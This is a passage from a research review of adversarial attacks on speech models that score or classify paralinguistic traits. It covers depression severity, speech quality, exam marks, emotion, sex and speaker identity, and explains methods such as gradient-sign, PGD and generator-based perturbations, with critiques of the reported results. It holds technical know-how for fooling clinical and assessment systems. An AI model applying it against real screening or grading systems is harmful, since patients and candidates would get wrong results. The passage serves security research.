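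A missed referral would not stand out either, because even without an attack, the system built by Tang and colleagues missed 10 of the 21 test participants whose true score was 10 or more. It also pulled scores towards the middle of the scale, underestimating people with true scores from 10 to 19 by about 2.4 points on average. A patient with a true score of 13 would typically get an estimate of about 10.6, which a small change could take below the cut-off.

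*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that an attack on a system in use succeeds only if it changes the prediction and also escapes detection. Escaping detection is easier when the target is a score. Anyone who plays the recording can notice a false transcript, but nobody can tell by listening to an interview that the score should have been 11.2. Repeated attacks on scores are easier to find than a single one. Tang and colleagues' system has a root-mean-square error of 4.13 points, so over 100 patients the average error would be uncertain by about 0.4. An auditor who had those patients' questionnaires could detect a consistent shift of 1.3.

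The example is weak because the voice may hardly affect the score. When Tang and colleagues swapped the audio features between participants, none of the full system's predictions changed, whereas swapping the transcripts changed more than 80% of them. On audio alone, the system did no better than predicting the average score for everyone, with an average error of 5.38 points. To lower a patient's score by altering the sound, an attacker would have to target an earlier stage of speech processing, either by corrupting the transcript or by disrupting the step that separates the patient's speech from the interviewer's.

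Other audio systems may depend more on the voice. Tang and colleagues used summary features supplied with the corpus, and suggest that encoders trained directly on the sound might find more. In *Depression Severity Estimation from Multiple Modalities*, Stepanov, Ghosh and Lathuiliere (2017) reported an error of 4.73 points from speech behaviour on a development set, though features from the transcripts did best on the test set. Tang and colleagues also warn that some audio models on their corpus may seem to work because they pick up the length of the interview from the silence added to equalise the recordings. A patient could shift such a model's score just by talking for longer.

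### Attacks on quality scores

The most direct evidence that a faint perturbation can move a speech score comes from models that rate sound quality. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao attacked DNSMOS, a network that rates the speech, the background noise and the overall quality of a recording from 1 to 5. They gave each score a target at the far end of the scale, so that anything above 3 had to become 1 and anything else had to become 5. Their attack minimised:

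‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₁ + 10 · ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁

F is the spectrum of the recording over time, f gives the three scores, and y is the target. The first term keeps the altered spectrum close to the original, and the second pulls the scores towards the target. They also capped the perturbation at 3% of the speech's peak, or about 30 decibels below it. In their printed example, a perturbation 36 decibels below the speech lowered scores of 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to almost exactly 1.

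The 35 listeners Lin and colleagues tested mostly heard no difference between the clips in each pair. For every pair, altered or identical, at least 71% said the two clips were the same, and one identical pair drew as many "different" answers as the most suspected altered pair. Each listener answered between 8 and 17 of the 30 questions correctly. Lin and colleagues compare this with the 15 expected from guessing, but 21 of the pairs were altered, so a listener who always answered "the same" would get only 9 right. We would expect such low scores from people who could not hear the perturbation. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the attack reached its target, so their results show that large shifts are possible but not how common they are.

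Huang and Toda had less success with UTMOS, a network that rates the naturalness of speech. They started from 30 clean clips and tried to lower the predicted score without changing the quality. They altered either the waveform, a spectrogram that a second network turned back into sound, or the internal codes of EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. Fourteen listeners then rated a sample of the results from 1 to 5. With the EnCodec attack, UTMOS's average score fell from 4.30 to 1.36, while the listeners' ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.11. The predicted score fell much further than the ratings, but listeners rated every version of the attack clearly below the originals, so none of them preserved the quality.

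Huang and Toda conclude that an attack which fully preserves quality was not achievable against UTMOS. Their evidence does not establish this, because their search could have missed such an attack. It ran for only 50 steps, and when it modified the waveform, the first step filled the clip with loud noise that the remaining steps had to undo. Lin and colleagues capped the perturbation from the start and compared spectra, which tended to hide it under the speech. They also attacked a different model and asked listeners whether they could hear a difference, while Huang and Toda asked for a rating of quality.

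The reverse attack worked much better: Huang and Toda degraded the sound badly while keeping the UTMOS score high. They judged the damage with an automatic measure and by listening themselves, but did not run a listening test. A score can therefore fail by staying the same when the true value changes, and a definition based on a minimum shift in the score would miss this. A comparable failure in health monitoring would be a severity score that stays level while a patient's speech deteriorates.

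### A higher mark for six extra words

People have an obvious reason to cheat on exams. *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems* (Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020) attacked systems that mark a spoken test of business English from 0 to 6. The researchers looked for one phrase that would raise any candidate's mark when added to the end of an answer. They used a simple stand-in model to narrow the vocabulary to 100 promising words. They then tried each word on the real grader, kept the one that raised the average mark the most, and repeated the process for the next word.

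Six words raised the average mark of 202 candidates by 0.84, from 3.49 to 4.33, and about 20 words took it to 5.7. Random phrases of the same length did not help. Before the attack, 60% of marks were within half a grade of the expert's mark. With the six words, only 27% were. The phrase had much less effect on graders that used hand-designed features of the text:

| Grader | Average mark, no phrase | With the phrase made for the neural text grader | With a phrase made for the Gaussian process |
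|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading the text | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.54 |
| Neural network using hand-designed features | 3.70 | 3.84 | 4.23 |
| Gaussian process (a statistical model) using hand-designed features | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.27 |

The increase of 0.84 is close to the neural grader's normal root-mean-square error of 0.73, so a single inflated mark would look plausible. But Raina and colleagues could identify many of the altered answers by comparing the neural grader's mark with the Gaussian process's mark, which rose by only 0.14.

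This is close to an attack on speech, but Raina and colleagues added the words to the transcript and left the audio alone. They did not test whether a candidate could say the phrase and have the recogniser transcribe it correctly, and the recogniser got about one word in five wrong. They also did not try to make the attack imperceptible, since an examiner would hear six irrelevant words. They chose the transcript because it affected the mark most. When they combined three neural graders, the best mixture gave the text a weight of 0.83, against 0.13 for rhythm and 0.04 for pronunciation. As with the depression scores, changing the words was the most effective way to change the result.

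### The scores that nobody seems to have attacked

No published study appears to have attacked a system that scores arousal, valence, age or the severity of an illness from speech. Attacks on emotion recognition, including those by Facchinetti and colleagues and those in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018), change emotion categories. The closest work on ratings is *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), which re-recorded speech through a robot and measured errors in arousal and valence. The noise wasn't designed to mislead the model, so the results are weak evidence of how much error an attacker could cause at worst.

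The gap is partly one in regression research generally. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that work on the robustness of regression has mostly considered linear models, which are far simpler than the networks that process speech. But there are plenty of speech systems that predict scores and could be tested. *BERSting at the Screams* evaluates two models that predict arousal, valence and dominance. Bhalla and colleagues assembled 27 tasks, six of which are severity scores, covering depression, dementia, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by a motor disorder). Each of their systems puts a single linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, so a white-box attacker could compute how every sample in a recording affects the score. An experiment on depression scores would first have to establish that they depend on the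 voice at all.

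## How did the first attack on paralinguistic models work?

Gong and Poellabauer posted the earliest known attack on paralinguistic models in 2017 and published it in 2018. The attack aimed to make a neural network mislabel a speaker's sex, emotion and identity. It used the gradients of a second, similar network to decide whether to raise or lower each sample of a recording. The target network's error rate rose two- to threefold. It is less clear how much of that rise came from choosing the direction of each change rather than from the added noise alone.

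### Which way to push each sample

The attack uses the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the network's loss J, which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. The attacker wants to make the loss larger. A small perturbation η changes it by approximately:

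J(x + η) − J(x) ≈ Σ ηᵢ · ∂J/∂xᵢ

The derivative ∂J/∂xᵢ measures how fast the loss rises as sample i rises. Each sample contributes its own term to the sum, and the limit |ηᵢ| ≤ ε applies to each sample separately. The best choice is therefore to add ε wherever the derivative is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ∇ₓJ for the list of derivatives. Suppose a recording had only three samples, with derivatives of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε were 0.02. The attacker would raise the first and third samples by 0.02 and lower the second by 0.02, which would increase the loss by about 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.016.

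The calculation takes little compute. Developers already use backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each weight, and an attacker who has the weights can extend the same procedure back to the input to find how the loss depends on it.

For a linear classifier the method is exact, because the derivatives keep the same signs wherever the input moves. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the derivatives change as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Gong and Poellabauer therefore applied the method twice, making it a short iterative attack. They report one value of ε for each result and no separate step size, so some samples may have moved by up to 2ε.

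Carlini and Wagner later tried a single step of the same method on DeepSpeech. The loss for their chosen sentence fell quickly at first, but levelled off well above the level at which the network would output that sentence. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the feature calculation and of the many recurrent steps. The single step could still cause untargeted errors, and an attack on a model with two or four labels needs little more than that.

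### The accumulation effect

Gong and Poellabauer explain the attack's power with an argument that they take from Goodfellow and colleagues and call the accumulation effect. Consider a neuron that takes the entire waveform as its input. It multiplies each of the n samples by a weight and adds up the results, so the perturbation shifts its activation by Σ wᵢηᵢ. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the terms are positive:

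shift = ε · Σ |wᵢ| = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε says nothing about n, so a longer recording allows a larger shift without a larger change to any sample.

For a six-second clip with n = 96,000, ε = 0.02 and m = 0.001, the shift is 0.02 × 0.001 × 96,000 = 1.92. That would raise the output of a neuron with the common tanh activation function from 0 to about 0.96, where the maximum is 1. If the signs were random, the terms would mostly cancel. The average shift would be zero, and its typical size would be εm√n, or about 0.006 if all the weights are equally large. Matching the signs makes the shift about 310 times as large, although both perturbations change every sample by the same magnitude.

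*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the claim that the shift grows linearly with n. Developers usually start a neuron with smaller weights when it has more inputs, to keep its activation from growing. Typical weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift grows in proportion to √n. Doubling the length of a clip would make the shift about 1.4 times as large, not twice as large as the original argument predicts. The advantage over random signs is still √n, because it does not depend on the size of the weights.

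A bigger difficulty is that neither of Gong and Poellabauer's networks contains such a neuron. Both cut the recording into frames of 40 milliseconds, or 640 samples, and a neuron in the first layer combines only 40 of those samples. Changes with matched signs shift that neuron's output about 6 times as much as changes with random signs. Later layers combine information from the whole clip, but only after many nonlinear steps. The formula εmn is therefore a heuristic for why small changes can matter, and it can't predict how far these networks' outputs will move.

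Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer firmer support, because their argument uses the gradient of the loss over all the inputs and doesn't require a single neuron that receives every input. They prove that, at the start of training, vulnerability grows with √n for a wide class of feedforward networks, including stacks of convolutional layers. In their experiments with images, the pattern persisted after training but weakened under strong regularisation (penalties that keep a network's response smooth). Their proof does not cover recurrent networks such as the one Gong and Poellabauer wanted to fool.

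### Why they altered the waveform

Earlier attackers had often changed acoustic features and then rebuilt the sound. Gong and Poellabauer describe a 2017 attack by Iter, Huang and Jermann that extracted MFCCs from a recording, perturbed them and turned the result back into audio. A 2015 attack on music classifiers altered spectrograms, which are also awkward to convert back because their frames overlap. If an attacker changes neighbouring values independently, the resulting spectrogram doesn't correspond to a real sound.

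Gong and Poellabauer had two objections to this approach. The first is that rebuilding the audio adds damage of its own:

total change = conversion loss + adversarial perturbation

They rebuilt speech from MFCCs with no attack added, and found as much distortion as their waveform method causes at ε = 0.101. That method had already reduced all their classifiers to random guessing at ε = 0.08. An attack that went through MFCCs would therefore distort the recording more, before any adversarial change was made, than the complete waveform attack did.

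Their other objection is that a small change to the features may not be a small change to the sound, because most features do not vary linearly with the waveform's amplitude. An attacker who minimises the change to the MFCCs may therefore change the audio more than necessary.

Both objections concern where the attacker makes the change, and neither implies that a system using MFCCs is safe from a waveform attack. Alzantot and colleagues wrote in January 2018 that the layers that compute MFCCs are not differentiable and that there is no efficient way to pass a gradient through them. But in the same month, Carlini and Wagner passed gradients through DeepSpeech's feature calculation to the individual audio samples. This let them alter the waveform directly, without rebuilding it from features.

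Gong and Poellabauer avoided the problem by attacking a model that takes raw audio as input. The model, which they call WaveRNN, follows a design that Trigeorgis and colleagues published in 2016. According to Gong and Poellabauer, this design was the first to use recurrent layers to predict paralinguistic labels directly from waveforms, and it had become a standard baseline. In WaveRNN, convolutional layers first process each 40-millisecond frame separately. A recurrent layer of 64 units then processes the frames in order, and the network outputs a label at the end.

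### Gradients that faded before they reached the start

Gong and Poellabauer computed the gradient of WaveRNN's loss and found that the derivatives for the first 60,000 of the 96,000 samples were close to zero. They wrote that the perturbation would therefore appear only near the end of the clip.

The cause lies in how a recurrent layer carries information. In its simplest form, the layer updates its state s at each frame t by combining the new input x with the previous state:

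sₜ = tanh(U·xₜ + W·sₜ₋₁)

U and W are matrices of weights. To find how an early frame affects the label, backpropagation has to multiply together one factor for every later step:

∂sₜ/∂sₜ₋₁ = diag(1 − sₜ²) · W

The first part of this factor is the slope of the tanh function, which always lies between 0 and 1. A six-second clip has 150 frames, so the gradient for the first frame is multiplied by 149 such factors. If each factor kept 90% of the gradient, about 0.00000015 of it would be left.

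Gong and Poellabauer's mathematical argument for this has a gap. They bound the size of each factor by 1, which is correct for the tanh slope, but they leave out the matrix W. If W is large, the factors can exceed 1, and a gradient that grew by 10% at each step would end up more than a million times larger. Even if the bound of 1 were correct, the product would not have to approach zero, because every factor could equal 1.

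Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) had given the full condition five years earlier, in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. With tanh, the gradient must vanish if the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1 in magnitude, and it can explode only if that magnitude is above 1. Their proof for tanh relies on the norm of the matrix, so the condition strictly applies to the largest singular value, as *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) states. Whether gradients vanish in a particular network therefore depends on its trained weights. The evidence that they vanished in WaveRNN comes from Gong and Poellabauer's measurement on a version with long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which are designed to retain information for longer.

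They describe the early gradients as not calculated effectively, but a gradient near zero can also be accurate. Pascanu and colleagues point out that when these products go to zero, the late state no longer depends on the early one. If that happened here, WaveRNN was insensitive to small changes in the first 60,000 samples. The sign of even a tiny gradient is plus or minus one, so the attack would still have changed those samples by the full ε, to little effect, unless the computer had rounded their gradients to exactly zero.

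Gong and Poellabauer also believed that the problem was inherent in recurrent networks. Carlini and Wagner's success against DeepSpeech, which also uses LSTM units, suggests that it depends on the task. A transcriber produces an output at every frame, so the gradient can reach each stretch of audio from a nearby output. When a network gives only one label, after the last frame, the gradient has to travel back through the whole recording to reach the earliest audio.

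### The stand-in model

To get usable gradients, Gong and Poellabauer built a second network, WaveCNN, and used it to compute every perturbation. It processes individual frames with the same layers as WaveRNN, then joins the outputs for all the frames and passes them through six more pairs of convolutional and pooling layers (a pooling layer shortens its input by keeping the largest of neighbouring values). Two ordinary layers then produce the label. Every frame passes through the same number of layers, so the gradient reaches the whole recording.

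WaveCNN was about as accurate as WaveRNN, the network it replaced. Both labelled the speaker's sex correctly 88% of the time. WaveRNN scored 84% on emotion and 69% on speaker identity, while WaveCNN scored 85% and 73%.

The attack on WaveCNN is white-box, while the attack on WaveRNN reuses perturbations made for WaveCNN. The conditions favoured transfer, because Gong and Poellabauer trained both networks on the same corpus and with identical front-end designs. They suggest that the shared design is one reason the perturbations transferred, since layers of the same shape are likely to learn similar filters from similar data. That is plausible, but they did not try a stand-in with a different front end, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a system whose design the attacker had to guess.

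### Three tasks, two networks

The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a corpus of two-person conversations with 10,039 utterances by five men and five women. Gong and Poellabauer set three tasks:

- **Sex:** male or female, using all the utterances.
- **Emotion:** angry or sad, using 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad utterances.
- **Identity:** which of four speakers, two men and two women, with about 900 utterances each.

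They trained on 75% of the data for each task, used 5% to tune the learning rate, and tested on the remaining 20%. They padded or cut each clip to six seconds and rescaled its samples to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | ε | Error of WaveRNN (target) | Error of WaveCNN (stand-in) | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.02 | 12% to 31% | 12% to 25% | 50% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% to 48% | 15% to 42.5% | 50% |
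| Identity | 0.032 | 31% to 62% | 29% to 44% | 75% |

(The paper's 29% clean error for WaveCNN on identity does not match the 73% accuracy it gives elsewhere, which would mean 27%.)

Some of these errors were there before the attack. Of the clips that WaveRNN had labelled correctly, the attack caused errors in at least 22% for sex, 38% for emotion and 45% for identity. The emotion test had only about 440 clips, so its error rates are uncertain by up to 5 percentage points either way, but the increases are far too large to be due to chance.

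The sex and emotion models made similar numbers of errors on clean speech, but errors on emotion rose much faster as ε increased. Gong and Poellabauer conclude that a model's ordinary accuracy does not predict its vulnerability. WaveCNN's error rate rose steadily with ε, while WaveRNN's stayed flat for small perturbations and then rose steeply past a certain level. One would expect that flat start from a network whose gradient is close to zero over most of the clip.

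Gong and Poellabauer chose easy tasks because there is little point in attacking a model that already performs badly. This choice also kept the classes balanced, but it makes the results harder to extend to a recogniser with seven or eight emotions. Anger and sadness usually sound very different, so a perturbation may have to change a clip more to switch its label between those two than between sadness and a neutral voice.

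### Was it the direction or just the noise?

Random guessing would give error rates of 50% and 75%, which Gong and Poellabauer describe as upper bounds. An attack could reach 100% by pushing every clip across the boundary between two labels, and Goodfellow and colleagues came close to that in their experiment with 3s and 7s. At ε = 0.02 the two emotion models were wrong 51% and 46.5% of the time, so their labels had become useless, but loud noise that buried the emotional cues could also have made them useless.

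The comparison between the networks raises the same doubt. WaveRNN did worse than WaveCNN on all three tasks, even though Gong and Poellabauer computed the perturbations to suit WaveCNN. On identity, WaveRNN's error rate reached 62%, against 44% for WaveCNN. Perhaps WaveRNN is simply less robust to any noise beyond a certain level.

Testing both models on white noise of the same size would have helped considerably to separate the effect of the noise's direction from that of its size. Gong and Poellabauer made such clips for their human listeners but do not report how the models labelled them. The paper's own figures can't separate the two effects, but the arithmetic of matched and random signs and the tests of random noise on speech recognisers make it likely that direction mattered a good deal.

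The noise was probably noticeable. Gong and Poellabauer give ε but no signal-to-noise ratio, so the ratio has to be estimated. If the samples of a rescaled clip have a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 from their midpoint, a perturbation of 0.02 in every sample gives a ratio of about 14 decibels, which is below the 20-decibel guideline for imperceptible noise. At the 0.032 used for identity, the ratio falls to about 10 decibels. The average IEMOCAP utterance lasts 4.46 seconds, so the padded clip would also contain a second and a half of silence, with no speech to mask the perturbation.

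### What ten listeners heard

Gong and Poellabauer played ten people five adversarial clips with ε = 0.02, five clips with an equal level of white noise, and five clips rebuilt from MFCCs, which gave 50 judgements for each kind of clip. For the adversarial clips, listeners identified the emotion correctly every time and the speaker's sex 98% of the time, and they always accepted the clip as natural speech. The white-noise clips scored 100% on all three questions.

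This is good evidence that the perturbation did not change the correct label for sex or for a choice between anger and sadness. The models' additional errors were therefore real errors, which is the hardest condition for attacks on emotion recognisers to meet. The evidence is weaker for subtler emotions, which noise might hide more easily. With only five clips of each kind, a few awkward recordings could also have changed the result.

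The naturalness score is much weaker evidence of whether people would notice the attack. Listeners also called every white-noise clip natural, so they evidently thought the question was about the voice, not the background. The test included no clean clips for comparison. Gong and Poellabauer liken the perturbation to ordinary noise and add that it spreads over a broad range of frequencies, which would make it hard to remove with simple filtering.

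The listening test left out speaker identity because participants would have had to know the voices already. Asking them whether two clips came from the same speaker would have avoided that problem. Listeners heard adversarial clips only at ε = 0.02, so the study doesn't show how people would judge the louder perturbation (ε = 0.032) used for the identity results.

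## How vulnerable are emotion recognisers to later attacks?

Later attacks change almost every label an unprotected emotion recogniser gives when the attacker knows the model, and often a large share when the attacker doesn't. Gong and Poellabauer had to compute a new perturbation for each clip, and they showed transfer only between two networks with the same front end. Work from 2020 and 2024 relaxed both limits, and another study compared seven attacks on a single design. Some of the largest reported effects come from altered spectrograms rather than sounds played to the system.

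### Training one attacker against several models

Ren, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*, trained a neural network to produce perturbations. It takes a log-Mel spectrogram x and outputs a perturbation of the same size, and the sum of the two is the attacked spectrogram x′. Training minimises:

loss = α · max(pₗ − p*, 0) + (1 − α) · d(x′, x)

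Here pₗ is the target model's score for the correct label, p* is its highest score for any other label, and d is the mean squared difference between the two spectrograms. The first term reaches zero once another label scores as high as the correct one. The second term keeps the change small, and α, set to 0.02, balances the two terms.

An attack network trained against one model may do poorly against the next. Fine-tuning it on the next model helps, but it then tends to forget how to fool the first. Training against all the models at once avoids this at the cost of more time and memory. Ren and colleagues tried lifelong learning, which takes the models in turn and adds a penalty for forgetting:

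loss + λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is a weight of the attack network, and θᵢ* is its value after training on the previous model. Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered for fooling the previous model, so important weights stay close to their old values while the others can move freely.

The targets were three convolutional networks with 4, 16 and 50 layers, which the same group had already attacked with the fast gradient sign method. The test corpus was DEMoS, which has 9,365 Italian clips from 68 speakers in seven induced emotional states. The table gives each network's unweighted average recall on the test set after the attack. Lower figures mean a stronger attack, and guessing would give 14.3%.

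| How the attack network learned | CNN-4 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against CNN-4 only | 21.9% | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Against ResNet-50 only | 56.0% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Against all three at once | 28.0% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| In turn, with ordinary fine-tuning | 41.4% | 28.8% | 18.9% |
| In turn, with lifelong learning | 38.5% | 26.4% | 33.4% |

Lifelong learning helped the attack network stay effective against CNN-4, but only by about 3 percentage points, and it made the attack on ResNet-50 much weaker. The attacks reduced the three targets' average recall to 32.8% with lifelong learning, 29.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 23.5% with joint training. Reversing the order of the targets gave a similar result. The argument for lifelong learning is therefore that it needs less training, since adapting to a new target took 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the first.

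The attack's transfer to a model not used in training improved less than the paper's title suggests. After lifelong learning on CNN-4 and VGG-16, the attack cut ResNet-50's recall to 46.9%, compared with 54.5% after training on CNN-4 alone. In the opposite direction, recall on the unseen CNN-4 fell only from 56.0% to 54.1%.

By the usual definition, only Ren and colleagues' results on unseen models are black-box. They call all their results black-box because the attacker does not know the target's parameters, but training the attack network by gradient descent requires the gradient of the target's scores, and they describe no way of estimating it from queries. They also do not report the size of the perturbations or any conversion back to sound, so the experiment tests how attacks transfer between spectrogram classifiers.

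### One pass instead of a search

Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *STAA-Net*, moved the attack to the waveform and tried to alter as few samples as possible. Finding the smallest set of samples that changes a label is computationally intractable for long recordings. They therefore split the perturbation into two lists of numbers and multiplied them sample by sample:

δ = v ⊗ m

The list v gives how far each sample would move, and m contains a 1 for each sample to alter and a 0 for each sample to leave alone.

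A single generator produces both lists. It is adapted from Wave-U-Net, an existing network for separating the sources in a recording. One half compresses the waveform into a shorter representation, and two parallel branches expand it back to full length. The first branch outputs the magnitudes, which the system clips to the range from −ε to ε. The second outputs a number u for each sample, and a threshold of 0.5 turns each u into a zero or a one. Because a hard threshold gives almost no usable gradient, training applies it at random only half the time.

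The generator learns by minimising:

L = L_adv + 0.001‖v‖₂ + 0.0001‖m‖₁ + 0.0001‖u − m‖₂

L_adv falls as the score for a wrong label rises relative to the score for the correct one. The next two terms penalise the size and number of changes, and the last pushes each u towards 0 or 1 so that applying the threshold has little effect when the generator is in use. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per clip and no longer needs the target model.

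Chang and colleagues trained generators against two recognisers: Emo18, a small network of 1.3 million parameters trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 with 90 million. They then tested the resulting clips on both and on two others, the small Zhao19 and a fine-tuned WavLM. They used DEMoS and 5,531 clips from IEMOCAP covering four emotions. On clean test speech, wav2vec 2.0 was right 91% of the time on DEMoS and 66% on IEMOCAP, while Emo18 was right 79% of the time on DEMoS and 51% on IEMOCAP.

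For comparison, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack. PGD takes many small steps of the fast gradient sign method and clips the perturbation to within ε after each one. The table gives attack success rates on the test sets.

| Corpus, and model used to make the attack | Method | Samples altered | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
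| DEMoS, Emo18 | PGD | 9.9% | 67.8% | 52.7% | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| DEMoS, Emo18 | STAA-Net | 6.3% | 78.5% | 53.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% |
| DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 23.1% | 74.2% | 65.1% | 99.1% | 33.6% |
| DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 12.9% | 78.1% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 52.1% |
| IEMOCAP, Emo18 | PGD | 29.2% | 80.3% | 61.3% | 41.1% | 40.4% |
| IEMOCAP, Emo18 | STAA-Net | 25.0% | 71.2% | 79.2% | 46.4% | 51.2% |
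| IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 15.9% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 91.8% | 35.7% |
| IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 4.6% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 65.3% | 45.6% |

PGD was far better than STAA-Net against the wav2vec 2.0 model it had full access to. STAA-Net transferred better in all twelve comparisons on models it had not trained against, usually while altering fewer samples. PGD tailors its search to one clip and one model, so it can exploit quirks of that model. STAA-Net's generator has to find patterns that work across a whole training set, and those are more likely to work on other models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, though, because Chang and colleagues restricted it to 20 steps and a small share of the samples, which is not how attackers normally use it.

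The transfer rates are also unstable. The generator trained on Emo18 fooled WavLM on 54% of the DEMoS validation clips but only 28% of the test clips, so differences of a few percentage points probably mean little.

These rates don't appear to count mistakes the models made without an attack. Another attack in the same comparison changed a single waveform sample per clip and scored 0% against Emo18 on IEMOCAP, where the model was wrong about half the time on clean speech. That attack would have scored nearly 50% if clean errors had counted as successes.

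STAA-Net took 0.01 seconds per clip, excluding the time needed to train its generator. PGD took between half a second and just over two seconds, and SparseFool, another attack that tries to change few values, took up to seven minutes. Chang and colleagues suggest that STAA-Net's speed would let an attacker add the perturbation to someone's speech as they talk. But their generator processes a complete clip of 6 or 8.7 seconds, which an attacker would not have until the person had finished speaking. They also report no test through a loudspeaker.

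### Fewer altered samples, but not necessarily less noise

Chang and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible because the signal-to-noise ratio on DEMoS is about 17 decibels, and they cite *SirenAttack*'s guideline of 20 decibels. That guideline doesn't apply to their ratio, which compares the highest peaks of the speech and the perturbation, whereas *SirenAttack* compares average powers. At a peak ratio of 17.5 decibels, the largest change is 13% of the largest sample in the speech. Chang and colleagues did not run a listening test, and they acknowledge that human evaluation would give a fuller picture.

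Changing fewer samples may do less to hide an attack than it seems. An isolated jump in a waveform is a click, which spreads its energy over all frequencies and so is hard to hide under a voice. On average, the attack altered 6.25% of samples on the DEMoS test set, exactly one in sixteen, and 12.5% on the validation set, or one in eight. Such round averages suggest that the generator may have learned a regular pattern instead of choosing positions to suit each clip. A change to every sixteenth sample would repeat 1,000 times a second, which people can hear easily.

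Sparsity had no consistent effect on transfer either. Without the sparsity term, the generators altered every sample. Success against WavLM then fell from 28% to 8% for the generator trained on Emo18, but rose from 52% to 73% for the one trained on wav2vec 2.0.

### Seven attacks on one design

Facchinetti and colleagues asked which attack does the most damage and whether that depends on the language or the speaker's sex. They built one recogniser, with convolutional layers followed by an LSTM layer, and trained a separate copy on each of three corpora of acted speech: EmoDB in German, EMOVO in Italian and RAVDESS in English. Each copy took a three-second log-Mel spectrogram of 33,408 values and chose one of five emotions. They tested seven untargeted attacks, all from an open software library.

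Five of the attacks are white-box:

- The fast gradient sign method, which Gong and Poellabauer applied twice, takes a single large step here.
- The basic iterative method repeats that step up to 100 times with a smaller step size. Like PGD, it clips the result after each step to stay within ε.
- DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current input and calculates the shortest move to the nearest boundary between labels. Because the network isn't really linear, it repeats the calculation until the label changes.
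- The saliency-map attack calculates how each input value affects the score of every label. It then changes the few values that most raise a chosen wrong label while lowering the original one, and repeats until the label switches.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack, which these researchers first devised for images, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once a wrong label wins. It searches for a good balance between the two, which makes it slow.

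The other two are black-box:

- The few-pixel attack changes at most ten values, by any amount. It starts with a population of random changes, combines them, and keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label.
- The boundary attack needs only the final label. It starts from a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

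For most attacks, Facchinetti and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one that gave the lowest accuracy. The last column of the table shows the average change to a spectrogram value across the three corpora, in standard deviations.

| Attack | German | Italian | English | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.20 to 1.07 |
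| Basic iterative | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.11 to 1.89 |
| Saliency map | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| Carlini and Wagner (max-norm) | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.027 to 0.053 |
| Few-pixel | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 0.0006 to 0.0009 |
| Boundary | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% | 0.76 to 1.31 |

The saliency-map attack seems the most effective. It cut accuracy to between 1% and 2% with an average change of 0.003, equivalent to moving about 100 of the 33,408 values by one standard deviation. The fast gradient sign method became less effective on English as its limit, ε, grew, with accuracy rising from 14.6% at the smallest ε to 20.7% at four times that value. The boundary attack matched the white-box attacks on German and Italian, but not on English, while using far less information.

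The ranking among the most successful attacks may mean very little. Even an attack that changed every label would not bring accuracy to zero, because the German model had mislabelled 9.1% of the clips before any attack, and changing a wrong label sometimes corrects it. The basic iterative, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner attacks all reduced accuracy to below the original error rate in every corpus. The basic iterative method also gave exactly the same accuracy at all five values of ε, as one would expect if the smallest had already changed every label.

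The same reasoning could explain why the saliency-map attack did best. It aims at a chosen label, and if the software picks that label at random from the four alternatives, a clip that the model originally misclassified will end up correctly classified about a quarter of the time. That would leave an accuracy of 2% to 3%, close to the observed figures. Both explanations assume that the attacks try to change the model's original label, whether or not it was correct. If so, the white-box attacks other than the fast gradient sign method were about equally successful, and the size of the change is a better basis for comparing them.

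### How large were the changes?

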